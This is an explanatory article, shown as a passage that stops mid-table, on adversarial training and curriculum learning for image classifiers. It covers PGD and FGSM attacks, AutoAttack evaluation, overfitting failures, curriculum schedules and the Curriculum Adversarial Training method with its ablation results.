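# Curriculum Learning and Staged Training for Adversarial Robustness

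## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and what can be staged

Staged robust training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand deliberately altered inputs while changing the attack, the data or the objective in a planned order. An attacker makes these inputs, called adversarial examples, by changing ordinary inputs slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets them wrong. Staged robust training draws on the older practices of curriculum learning, which puts easy material before hard, and staged transfer, which trains a model on one objective and then continues from its weights on another. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

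Szegedy and colleagues described the weakness in 2013. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. When they let a simple attack shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%. To counter such attacks, they trained on adversarial examples, as others had already done with weaker attacks. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, regard Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' version of adversarial training as the standard one.

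### Budgets and worst cases

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly puts an input x in class c, then another valid input z is an adversarial example at x when the classifier puts z in a different class and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

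A norm is a way to measure the distance between the original image and the altered one. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may alter every pixel value in the image, but none by more than 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm measures the overall length of the change, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same ℓ2 norm as a small change to many. The same number sets a different budget in each norm.

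A classifier with two inputs can illustrate the worst case. Its weights are (2, −1), and it outputs "yes" whenever the weighted sum is positive. The input (0.6, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the classifier correctly outputs "yes". An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does the most damage by lowering the first value by ε and raising the second by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε. The score is still 0.7 at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 it is −0.2 and the classifier makes an error. The score reaches zero at ε = 1/3, so no attack with a smaller budget can change the answer.

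Now suppose a weaker attacker has the same budget of 0.4 but lowers both values. The score only drops to 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the classifier looks safe when it isn't. The two attackers have the same budget but differ in attack strength, which is how close an attack comes to the worst perturbation within the budget. Some staged methods raise attack strength over time, while others raise the budget.

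### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Adversarial training puts an attacker between the data and the loss:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For an image x with label y, the inner maximization finds the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The expectation E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimization chooses the weights that make the average smallest. In practice, the training program attacks a batch of images using the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats this with the next batch. The attacks have to be fresh because an adversarial example made against earlier weights may be harmless to the current ones.

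For the two-input classifier the inner maximum has an exact answer, since the gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest) is the same everywhere. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, treats a neural network as if it were linear too. It computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out, this is guaranteed to be optimal if the gradient stays constant across the whole region that the budget allows. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, makes a weaker assumption by taking smaller steps and looking again after each one:

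1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken k steps.

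PGD(k) denotes the attack with k steps. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD(7), using a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but experiments suggest that it usually comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They also saw the loss level off after a few steps, as did Croce and Hein, who concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. PGD(20) is not twice as strong as PGD(10), so a schedule that adds steps at a steady rate may add most of its difficulty at the beginning.

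The weight update also needs justification, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. The theorem gives less support for training with a deliberately weak attack, because the update then uses the gradient at a perturbation other than the worst one.

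Mądry and colleagues reported a failure that is a natural argument for staging. When they trained small networks against PGD from the start, the networks learned to give every image the same class, although they could have become accurate classifiers with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to limited capacity and used larger networks. A gentler start could be an alternative only if a small network can represent a robust solution but fails to reach it when trained against PGD from the start.

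### Testing a robust model

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a specific attack at a specific perturbation budget, and it can vary considerably with the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD(7) and 45.8% under PGD(20). Every such robust accuracy figure is an upper limit on the true one, because another attack might succeed where the one used failed.

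PGD can fail badly, which Croce and Hein traced to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, which goes flat when a model is very confident. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to step in.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs without hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested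 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models. One of the 49 had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the PGD attack with the other loss. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it came into common use. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* had used it to rank more than 120 defence models by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022. A gain of two or three points from staged training, if measured only with PGD, is no larger than the error a weak test can introduce.

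The worst overestimates of robustness often come from gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients don't help an attack find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one in part. They also listed warning signs, including a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attacker who cannot see the model's weights beating one who can, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size sometimes failing. They judged that adversarial training with PGD does not depend on masked gradients, which is largely why later work builds on it.

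### What adversarial training costs and how it fails

Each attack step requires another pass forward and backward through the network. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, therefore put the cost of training with N attack steps at about N times that of standard training. They measured the saving from a single step on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same speed-up techniques for each method and testing with PGD(50) and ten restarts:

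| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| PGD(7) | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The zero in the first row is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training with single-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had become highly nonlinear around each image, so a single large step no longer found the perturbations that fool it.

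Wong and colleagues credited the random start with preventing this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed, with good evidence. With the recommended step size, the random start prevented the collapse up to a perturbation budget of 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. They argued that a random start helps only by making the average perturbation shorter. Plain FGSM with its step size reduced to 7/255 did about as well, reaching 45.35% robust accuracy against 45.60% with the random start, with early stopping in both cases. If they are right, a schedule that begins with small perturbations may postpone the collapse without removing its cause. Judging by the title of *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), researchers were still investigating the cause that year.

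Multi-step training has a slower-developing problem called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls while robust accuracy on training data still rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and recorded 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD(10) shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then 48.6% at the end. Keeping the earlier weights matched the gains of nearly all the newer algorithms they considered. A staged method that stops near its peak can therefore look eight points better than an ordinary method that runs to the end, even if the order of its stages had no effect.

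Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The architecture that reached 95.2% with standard training reached 87.3% with adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy can be unavoidable in a simple setting, and argued that robust models learn different features. In the two-input classifier, for example, each unit of weight lets the attacker shift the score by ε, so a feature whose useful signal is smaller than ε helps on clean inputs but hurts under attack. Adversarial training pushes the model to stop using that feature.

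Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into natural error, on images the model already gets wrong, and boundary error, on images it gets right but an attacker can alter to make it fail. Their training method, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for changing the prediction when the image changes within the attacker's budget. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight, so whoever trains the model can choose the balance between accuracy and robustness.

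Whether the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in real data remains open. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) cites work showing no inherent conflict when classes are well separated, while *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists years of remedies and still calls the trade-off hard to handle. The answer limits how much staging can help, because a better order of training might recover accuracy lost to poor optimisation, but not accuracy that depends on features an attacker can flip.

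### What can be staged

Most staged methods aim either at the computing cost or at the lost clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues add a more basic motive, asking whether worst-case examples are always suitable for training. There are plenty of places to intervene: Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, write the whole procedure as one algorithm with separate settings for the data, the attack, the labels and the optimiser. A schedule is a rule that says when training moves on to harder material, and it can govern any of the following:

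- The number of attack steps. The budget stays fixed, and early attacks are cheaper and usually weaker.
- The budget. Here the problem itself changes, because a model that is robust at 2/255 may have no robustness at 8/255.
- The choice of examples, which needs a difficulty measure, a rule for saying how hard an example is.
- The labels, for instance broad categories before narrow ones.
- The share of standard training, meaning how much of the run uses unaltered images and at what point.
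- The starting weights, which may be random or come from a standard model, a large pretrained one or a model that is already robust.

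## How easy-to-hard training works in general machine learning

Curriculum learning trains a neural network on easy examples before hard ones, much as schools teach arithmetic before calculus, whereas ordinary training presents examples in random order. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) traces the idea to animal training, where psychologists call it shaping, and to a 1985 robotics experiment. In that experiment, Selfridge and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, starting with long, light poles and moving on to shorter, heavier ones.

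Jeffrey Elman made the first attempt in supervised learning in 1993. He trained recurrent networks on a grammar-learning task and restricted the training data at first, an approach he called "starting small".

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named and formally defined curriculum learning in 2009. In one of their experiments, a network learned to recognise regular shapes such as squares and circles, then more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. In another, they trained a language model on text containing only the most common words, then expanded the vocabulary in stages. The curriculum improved results in both experiments. Because the regular shapes added training images, they also trained a network on both sets of shapes mixed together. It did worse than the network that saw the regular shapes first, which suggests that the order mattered, not only the extra data.

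Their definition treats a curriculum as a sequence of data distributions:

Q_t(z) ∝ W_t(z) P(z)

P(z) is the probability of drawing example z from the target data, W_t(z) is the weight the curriculum gives z at step t, and Q_t is the distribution training draws from at that step. The entropy of Q_t, a measure of its variety, must rise over time. No example's weight may fall, and the final Q_t must equal P. With four examples, training might begin by drawing evenly from the easiest two (1 bit of entropy) and end by drawing evenly from all four (2 bits). Many later methods relax these conditions, and some researchers now use "curriculum" for any planned reweighting of the data, even one that puts hard examples before easy ones.

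Bengio and colleagues compared a curriculum to a continuation method, a way of minimizing a function that has many local minima. The optimiser first works on a smoothed version of the function, where only the broad valleys remain, then restores the detail in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. In *Curriculum Learning*, Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) apply the same explanation to curricula that enlarge the network or change the task. This explanation depends on easy examples producing a smoother loss, which is plausible but does not follow from the definition.

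Wang and colleagues describe a second explanation, based on label noise. Large datasets contain wrong labels, and mislabelled examples tend to look hard, so a model that starts with the easy examples starts with the cleaner ones. This benefit should disappear on perfectly labelled data, where smoothing could still help.

### A difficulty measure and a schedule

An easy-to-hard curriculum needs a difficulty measure and a schedule. In a fixed curriculum, people choose both before training starts. Common difficulty measures are sentence length and word rarity for text, the number of objects for images, and the amount of background noise for audio. For one image measure, researchers measured how long people took to say whether a picture contained a given object, then trained a model to predict the difficulty of new pictures. Such measures are easy to understand, but an image that is easy for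 a person may be hard for a network, and a fixed ranking cannot adapt to what the network has learned.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the schedule with a classifier for photographs of fruit. It starts with the easiest 40% of each class and gains another 5% per epoch, so it reaches the full dataset after 12 epochs. This is a linear schedule. Two alternatives cover the same range at a different pace, where p₀ is the starting share and T is the number of epochs until all the data is in use:

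| Schedule | Share of data at epoch t | Epoch 3 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | p₀ + (1 − p₀)t/T | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Square root | √(p₀² + (1 − p₀²)t/T) | 61% | 76% | 89% |
| Geometric | p₀^(1 − t/T) | 50% | 63% | 80% |

Under the linear schedule, each new group of examples joins a larger pool than the last, so training samples the new examples less often. The square-root schedule compensates by adding fewer examples as the pool grows. The geometric schedule spends more time on the easiest examples. In the language experiments that Wang and colleagues review, square-root schedules and steeper variants did slightly better than the others.

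### Keeping or dropping the easy examples

Many curricula sort the data into buckets from easy to hard and spend a fixed number of epochs on each stage. A Baby Step schedule adds each new bucket to those already in use, while a One-Pass schedule drops the old bucket and trains only on the new one.

With five equal buckets and one epoch per stage, One-Pass goes through five buckets' worth of data, while Baby Step goes through 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 and so makes three times as many weight updates. Baby Step's last stage also contains the entire dataset, whereas One-Pass ends with only the hardest fifth. One-Pass risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier while it trains on something new. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason One-Pass is less popular and often performs worse.

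Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, classified 107 curricula from 90 papers on language processing and found that most keep the easy examples in the training set as harder ones are added. Experiments that compare schedules usually vary the pace or reverse the order. Few test whether to keep the earlier data, although this choice can greatly change the distribution a model trains on.

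### Self-paced learning

Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed in 2010, uses the model's own loss as the difficulty measure. It chooses the weights w and a set of switches v at the same time:

min over w, v of Σ v_i L_i(w) − λ Σ v_i, where each v_i is 0 or 1

L_i is the loss on example i, and v_i = 1 means the example is used in training. The second term lowers the total for each example included. Without it, including no examples would minimize the total. For fixed weights, including example i changes the total by L_i − λ, so the total is lowest when every example with a loss below λ is included. Training alternates between choosing the values of v_i and updating the weights on the chosen examples, and λ rises over time.

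For four examples with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6, the choice goes as follows:

| λ | Losses of the included examples | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 | 3.2 − 8.0 = −4.8 |

At λ = 0.6, adding the third example would raise the objective from −0.5 to −0.2, so it stays out for now. The losses in the table are fixed, but in real training they change with every update. If the third example's loss fell from 0.9 to 0.55, it would enter at λ = 0.6 without any change to the schedule. An example can also drop out if its loss rises above λ.

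When the difficulty measure depends on the current model, a curriculum may appear to progress because the schedule advanced, because the difficulty estimates changed, or both. Toborek and colleagues call this an attribution problem and recommend reporting how the estimates change separately from the schedule. Otherwise, readers may credit a well-chosen schedule for a gain that came from constantly re-ranking the examples.

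### Letting a teacher score the examples

Early in training, a model's loss on an image is a poor measure of difficulty, since a high loss may soon fall. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) therefore distinguishes difficulty for the current model from difficulty for the target model, the one that training is meant to produce. Self-paced learning and hard example mining both rank examples by the current model's loss, but the first favors low-loss examples and the second high-loss ones. Both have worked in some settings, so ranking by current loss does not determine whether to start with low-loss or high-loss examples.

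Hacohen and Weinshall used a teacher to estimate how difficult each training image is for the target model, or student. In the transfer version, which Weinshall, Cohen and Amir introduced in 2018, the teacher is a large network already trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. A simple classifier learns the new classes from the features this network extracts from the training images, and its confidence in each image becomes that image's score. The student still starts from random weights, so the teacher is used only to rank the images. In the self-taught version, the student first trains normally, scores the images itself, and then restarts from scratch with the resulting curriculum.

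In the main experiment, a small network learned to tell apart five kinds of small mammal using 2,500 training images from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Hacohen and Weinshall compared the curriculum with ordinary training, with the reverse order, and with a control that used the same schedule but ranked the images at random. They repeated each condition 50 times. The random control performed about as well as ordinary training. With transfer scores, the network learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy, and the self-taught curriculum led to a similar final accuracy. Self-paced scores lowered accuracy throughout training, especially at the beginning.

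Hacohen and Weinshall's treatment of the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is as important as their control. Training on a small pool of easy images has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, so a curriculum can outperform ordinary training simply because the ordinary model's learning rate was too low. They tuned the learning rate separately for each condition and tried about as many settings for ordinary training as for the curricula. They noted that the 2018 experiments lacked this tuning and might therefore have produced unreliable results.

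The advantage also appeared on other groups of CIFAR-100 classes, on seven kinds of cat from ImageNet, and on all of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was smaller with a larger network, for which Hacohen and Weinshall ran only three repetitions. A schedule that started with the easiest images and then switched to all of them worked about as well as one with many steps. Most of the benefit seems to come early, so a precise ranking of the harder images may be unnecessary.

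Hacohen and Weinshall also derived what a curriculum does to the training objective. They replaced each loss L_i with a utility U_i = e^(−L_i), which is high when the loss is low. If training draws example i with probability p_i, the expected utility is

Σ p_i U_i = Ū + Σ (p_i − 1/N)(U_i − Ū)

where Ū is the ordinary average over N examples. The last sum is a covariance, which is positive when the curriculum favours examples that the model already fits well. For the four losses in the self-paced example, Ū is 0.51. Drawing only from the easiest two raises the expected utility to 0.71, so the covariance term contributes 0.20. If the best possible weights also have the highest covariance with the curriculum, the curriculum leaves the best solution where it was and makes it stand out more from the alternatives. That condition is difficult to verify in practice, because it concerns the very weights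 that training is trying to find.

In *Training Dynamics for Curriculum Learning*, Christopoulou, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2022) tested a curriculum on language models, using a teacher of the same size and type as the student. They first fine-tuned the teacher and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label over the course of training. Examples with a high average probability counted as easy. They then fine-tuned the student, a pretrained RoBERTa model, on a schedule based on these averages.

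In paraphrase recognition, the best curriculum tested by Christopoulou and colleagues barely changed accuracy on test data of the same kind as the training data, which was 93.77% with random order and 94.02% with the curriculum. On sentence pairs from Twitter, accuracy rose from 72.18% to 81.33%. The Twitter result is tentative because there were only three runs per method and the random-order result had a spread of 5.45 points. The curriculum also gave extra weight to the most uncertain examples, so the order may not explain all of the improvement.

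### Does the order itself help?

A curriculum sorts the data, but it also makes the training set grow, which might help in any order. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, separated the two effects on a much larger scale, training more than 25,000 models. They ranked each image by how reliably networks that had not trained on it classified it. They then combined 180 schedules for growing the training set with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. For each of the 540 combinations, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, three times on CIFAR-10 and three times on CIFAR-100. Every run made 35,200 weight updates, equal to 100 ordinary epochs.

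Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary training 540 times, because the best of 180 schedules could score well by luck alone. If the schedules made no difference and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of 180 would still score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. To give ordinary training the same advantage, they divided its runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. Many schedules beat the average of the ordinary runs, whichever order they used, but none beat the best-group baseline by a statistically significant margin. On CIFAR-10, the highest average accuracy came from a random order.

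The order did matter when training was short. The easy-first order still gave no benefit with 17,600 updates, but it beat ordinary training with 1,760, and by a larger margin with 352, about one pass through the data. Putting the hard images first did not help. At 352 updates the random order also consistently beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from concentrating on a smaller set of images.

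The easy-first order also helped when labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, and the curriculum beat the alternatives by a large margin at every level. However, the best schedules at 20% and 60% left the mislabelled images out for the entire run. Deleting those images and shuffling the rest might have worked just as well. The experiment supports the idea that curricula avoid noise, but it provides little evidence about whether hard examples are more useful after easy ones.

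These results are compatible with Hacohen and Weinshall's, whose clearest gains came from a small network and a few thousand images. They too found that curricula helped more on tasks where ordinary training did badly, and less with a larger network. Wu and colleagues used a large network, 45,000 training images and long runs. The experiments also scored the images' difficulty differently, so training length and network size may not explain the whole gap in results.

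Wu and colleagues argued that short training on noisy data resembles how large language models learn, since these models see much of their text only once. They described curricula as standard practice for GPT-3 and T5. This practice consists of sampling some text sources more often than others, which need not involve any order, so it is weak evidence for putting easy text first.

A more recent experiment is more consistent with a benefit from ordering examples. In *Dual-Criterion Curriculum Learning*, Abel, Campagne and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast electricity use, weather, influenza cases and other time series. They split the training data into five buckets and compared nine strategies on five datasets, with ten runs each. One strategy filled the buckets at random, another ranked examples by loss, and a third, the grid method, combined loss with density, which measures how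 many similar examples the data contains. The table gives each strategy's average rank, where 1 would mean the lowest error on every dataset.

| Strategy | One-Pass | Baby Step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Random buckets | 4.40 | 4.30 |
| Ranked by loss | 5.30 | 6.60 |
| Grid of loss and density | 3.60 | 2.40 |

Random buckets did better on average than both ordinary training and buckets ranked by loss. On the weather data, random buckets with a Baby Step schedule had 87% less error than ordinary training, although they contained no information about difficulty. Baby Step makes three times as many updates as One-Pass, but the results for ordinary training are the same in the comparisons with each schedule. Ordinary training therefore cannot have made as many updates as the curriculum in both comparisons, and some of Baby Step's advantage may come from longer training.

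The grid method still ranked ahead of random buckets, so a good difficulty measure may have some benefit of its own. But the benefit varied between datasets. Another mixture of loss and density cut the One-Pass error on data from electricity transformers to 0.129, against 1.004 for random buckets, but more than doubled the error on the weather data. Comparing such a curriculum only with ordinary training, on a single dataset, could therefore be misleading.

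Some curricula create easy examples by altering the data, for instance by shortening a text or adding a mild disturbance. Toborek and colleagues point out that this also works like data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies. They recommend comparing such a curriculum with a baseline that contains the same altered examples, as Bengio and colleagues did when they mixed the two sets of shapes. If the baseline has only the original data, researchers cannot tell whether the gain came from the altered examples or from their order.

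### Starting from trained weights

A curriculum usually keeps one task and changes the data, while staged transfer changes the task or the objective. Toborek and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the correct answer for a given input changes. Training on clear film reviews and then ambiguous ones is a curriculum, because "positive" and "negative" keep their meaning. If the model then has to choose from a list of emotions instead, the same sentence has a new correct answer, so this is staged transfer.

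The most common form is pretraining followed by fine-tuning. A network first learns from a large general dataset. A developer then keeps its backbone, the part that turns an input into useful features, and replaces the final layer with one for the new task. Training continues, often with a low learning rate so that the updates don't erase what the backbone has learned. RoBERTa was already pretrained when Christopoulou and colleagues began their experiments.

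Pretraining can help simply because it adds data and computation, regardless of whether easy tasks come before hard ones. A fair test of the order compares models trained with the same data and computation but in different orders. Otherwise, it is easy to mistake a benefit from extra training for a benefit from better starting weights.

Trained weights can also be a worse starting point than random ones. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams reported in 2020 that a network trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 and then on the whole dataset did worse on test images than one trained on the whole dataset from random weights. Both networks fitted the training images about equally well, so the difference was in generalisation. Because the first half was chosen at random, the difficulty of its images cannot explain the harm. Shrinking the weights and adding a little random noise before the second stage largely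 repaired it.

Wu and colleagues saw no such damage when their training sets grew in random order. A likely reason is that Ash and Adams ran the first stage until the network converged, whereas Wu and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually throughout training. Many of their networks would have started training on the full dataset while updates were still large enough to change them considerably. If this is right, the harm depends on how long the first stage lasts and on the learning rate when training on the full dataset begins.

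The optimiser may also carry information from one stage to the next. Many optimisers use a running average of past gradients, known as momentum, in each update. After a switch, this average still reflects the old stage. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that experiments on curricula rarely separate the effect of the data order from the effect of this leftover state. A staged method that resets the optimiser or raises the learning rate at each switch therefore changes the optimiser as well as the data.

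### When the hard examples depend on the model

Adversarial training differs from curricula with fixed datasets because each weight update can change the training examples themselves, not just how hard they are for the model.

For the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1) and a budget of 0.4, the worst attack moves the input (0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6) and causes an error. Suppose training then changes the weights to (1, 0.5). The old adversarial example now scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, well on the correct side of zero. The worst attack on the new weights lowers both values, to (0.2, −0.2), and reduces the score to 0.1. The hardest input within the same budget has therefore changed, and it no longer causes an error.

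A teacher cannot rank the adversarial examples in advance, because most of them don't exist until the attack runs. A schedule can set the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps, but difficulty also depends on the model's current weights, so two models on the same schedule can face attacks of quite different difficulty. This makes the attribution problem harder than in self-paced learning, where the list of examples stays the same.

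Adversarial training also resembles hard example mining more than a curriculum, since it searches for the altered version of each image with the highest current loss. Starting with a weak attack produces examples that are easier for the current model, but not necessarily for the finished robust model, which is the kind of easiness that worked for Hacohen and Weinshall. The control that Toborek and colleagues recommend also applies here. A second model should receive the same mixture of weak and strong attacks in random order.

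A robust model is tested against the strongest attack available at the full perturbation budget, so training on weaker attacks helps only if it prepares the weights for stronger ones. Leaving out the hardest examples worked for Wu and colleagues when the labels were wrong, but here it would leave the model untrained on the attacks it has to withstand.

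## Raising the number of attack steps: Curriculum Adversarial Training

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to bring an easy-to-hard schedule to adversarial training. Its method, CAT, keeps the perturbation budget fixed and gives the attack more steps as training goes on. Cai, Du and colleagues were responding to the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains on CIFAR-10 against PGD(7) from the first update. They argued that a network facing such a strong attack from the start overfits to it and does badly on new images. Their best CIFAR-10 network beat plain adversarial training by 23 points, but their own breakdown of the method shows that the curriculum alone did not produce this gain.

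### From PGD(0) to PGD(K)

CAT divides training into lessons numbered from 0 to K. Lesson 0 uses unaltered images, lesson 1 uses PGD(1), and so on up to PGD(K) in lesson K. For CIFAR-10, Cai and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 and K at 7. For SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers, they set the budget at 12/255 and K at 10.

After each epoch of lesson l, the training program measures the share of validation images that the network classifies correctly under every attack from PGD(0) to PGD(l). When that share has not reached a new high for ten epochs, the program starts the next lesson from the best weights so far. For example, if lesson 3 peaks at its 14th epoch, it runs until the 24th, and lesson 4 starts with the weights from the 14th.

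*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, a 2020 paper on a rival method, argues that CAT needs domain knowledge to decide when to add steps. This is only partly fair, because results on the validation images determine when steps are added, though people still have to choose K and the ten epochs of patience.

The effect on computing time is not entirely clear. Early lessons take little computation, and Cai and colleagues reported that the basic curriculum shortened training considerably. Bai and colleagues also list shorter training among the advantages of curriculum methods. But if every CIFAR-10 lesson ends with ten wasted epochs, the program discards 80 in all. Validation also takes more computation as the lessons progress. In lesson 7, each validation image undergoes seven attacks totaling 1 + 2 + ... + 7 = 28 steps, while each training image undergoes only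 seven steps.

### Mixing and rounding

The basic curriculum did not make networks more robust, so Cai and colleagues added two components. The first, batch mixing, counters forgetting. Each batch in lesson l contains equal numbers of examples from PGD(0), PGD(1) and so on up to PGD(l), rather than only PGD(l) examples. With their batch size of 200, a batch in lesson 7 contains 25 images for each of the eight levels, including 25 unaltered ones. Mixing therefore halves the average number of attack steps in that lesson, from 7 to 3.5, and only an eighth of the batch is attacked with all 7 steps.

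The second component is quantization, or rounding each pixel value to one of a small number of levels. It is used when the network classifies test images and doesn't affect the curriculum. Cai and colleagues got the best results with 4 bits, which gives 16 levels spaced about 16 apart on the 0–255 brightness scale. An attacker who can change a pixel value by up to 8 in either direction can then reach about two levels.

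They argued that this leaves the attacker so few options that strong and weak attacks will often produce the same rounded image, so a network trained on weak attacks can also resist strong ones. But a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and two choices for each gives 2^3072 possible images. No network could see more than a tiny fraction of them in training.

### The headline result

Cai and colleagues measured empirical worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if every attack in a set fails on it. Their set contained PGD with thirteen step counts from 1 to 100, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, and black-box attacks, which do not use the defended network's weights. On CIFAR-10, with a DenseNet-161 network, plain adversarial training scored 46.18% and CAT scored 69.27%. Clean accuracy was 90.36%, against 95.70% for the same network with standard training.

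For SVHN, Cai and colleagues reported a rise from 40.38% to 75.66%. The first figure is from a DenseNet-161 and the second from a ResNet-50, but the gain on DenseNet-161 alone was almost as large, at 34 points. The SVHN baseline is less convincing than the CIFAR-10 one. With ResNet-50, plain adversarial training reached only 19.59%, and its training accuracy hardly improved for a long time. Cai and colleagues found no obvious bug in their code and suggested that the network might be too small.

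Early stopping probably does not explain CAT's gain on CIFAR-10. CAT limits robust overfitting by returning to its best weights after every lesson. In the paper's plot of ResNet-50 training, the plain method did overfit, with robust accuracy on test images peaking at around 45% and then declining. But its result in the table is 45.39%, close to that peak, and CAT passed 60%.

### Taking the method apart

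Cai and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of their method to find out which ones matter. The table below gives the empirical worst-case accuracy for each combination they tried. Its labels use "rounding" for quantization and "mixing" for batch mixing.

| Training and test method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | SVHN, ResNet-50 | SVHN, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.18% | 19.59% | 40.38% |
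| Plain, with rounding | 46.27% | 47.04% | 19.59% | 61.86% |
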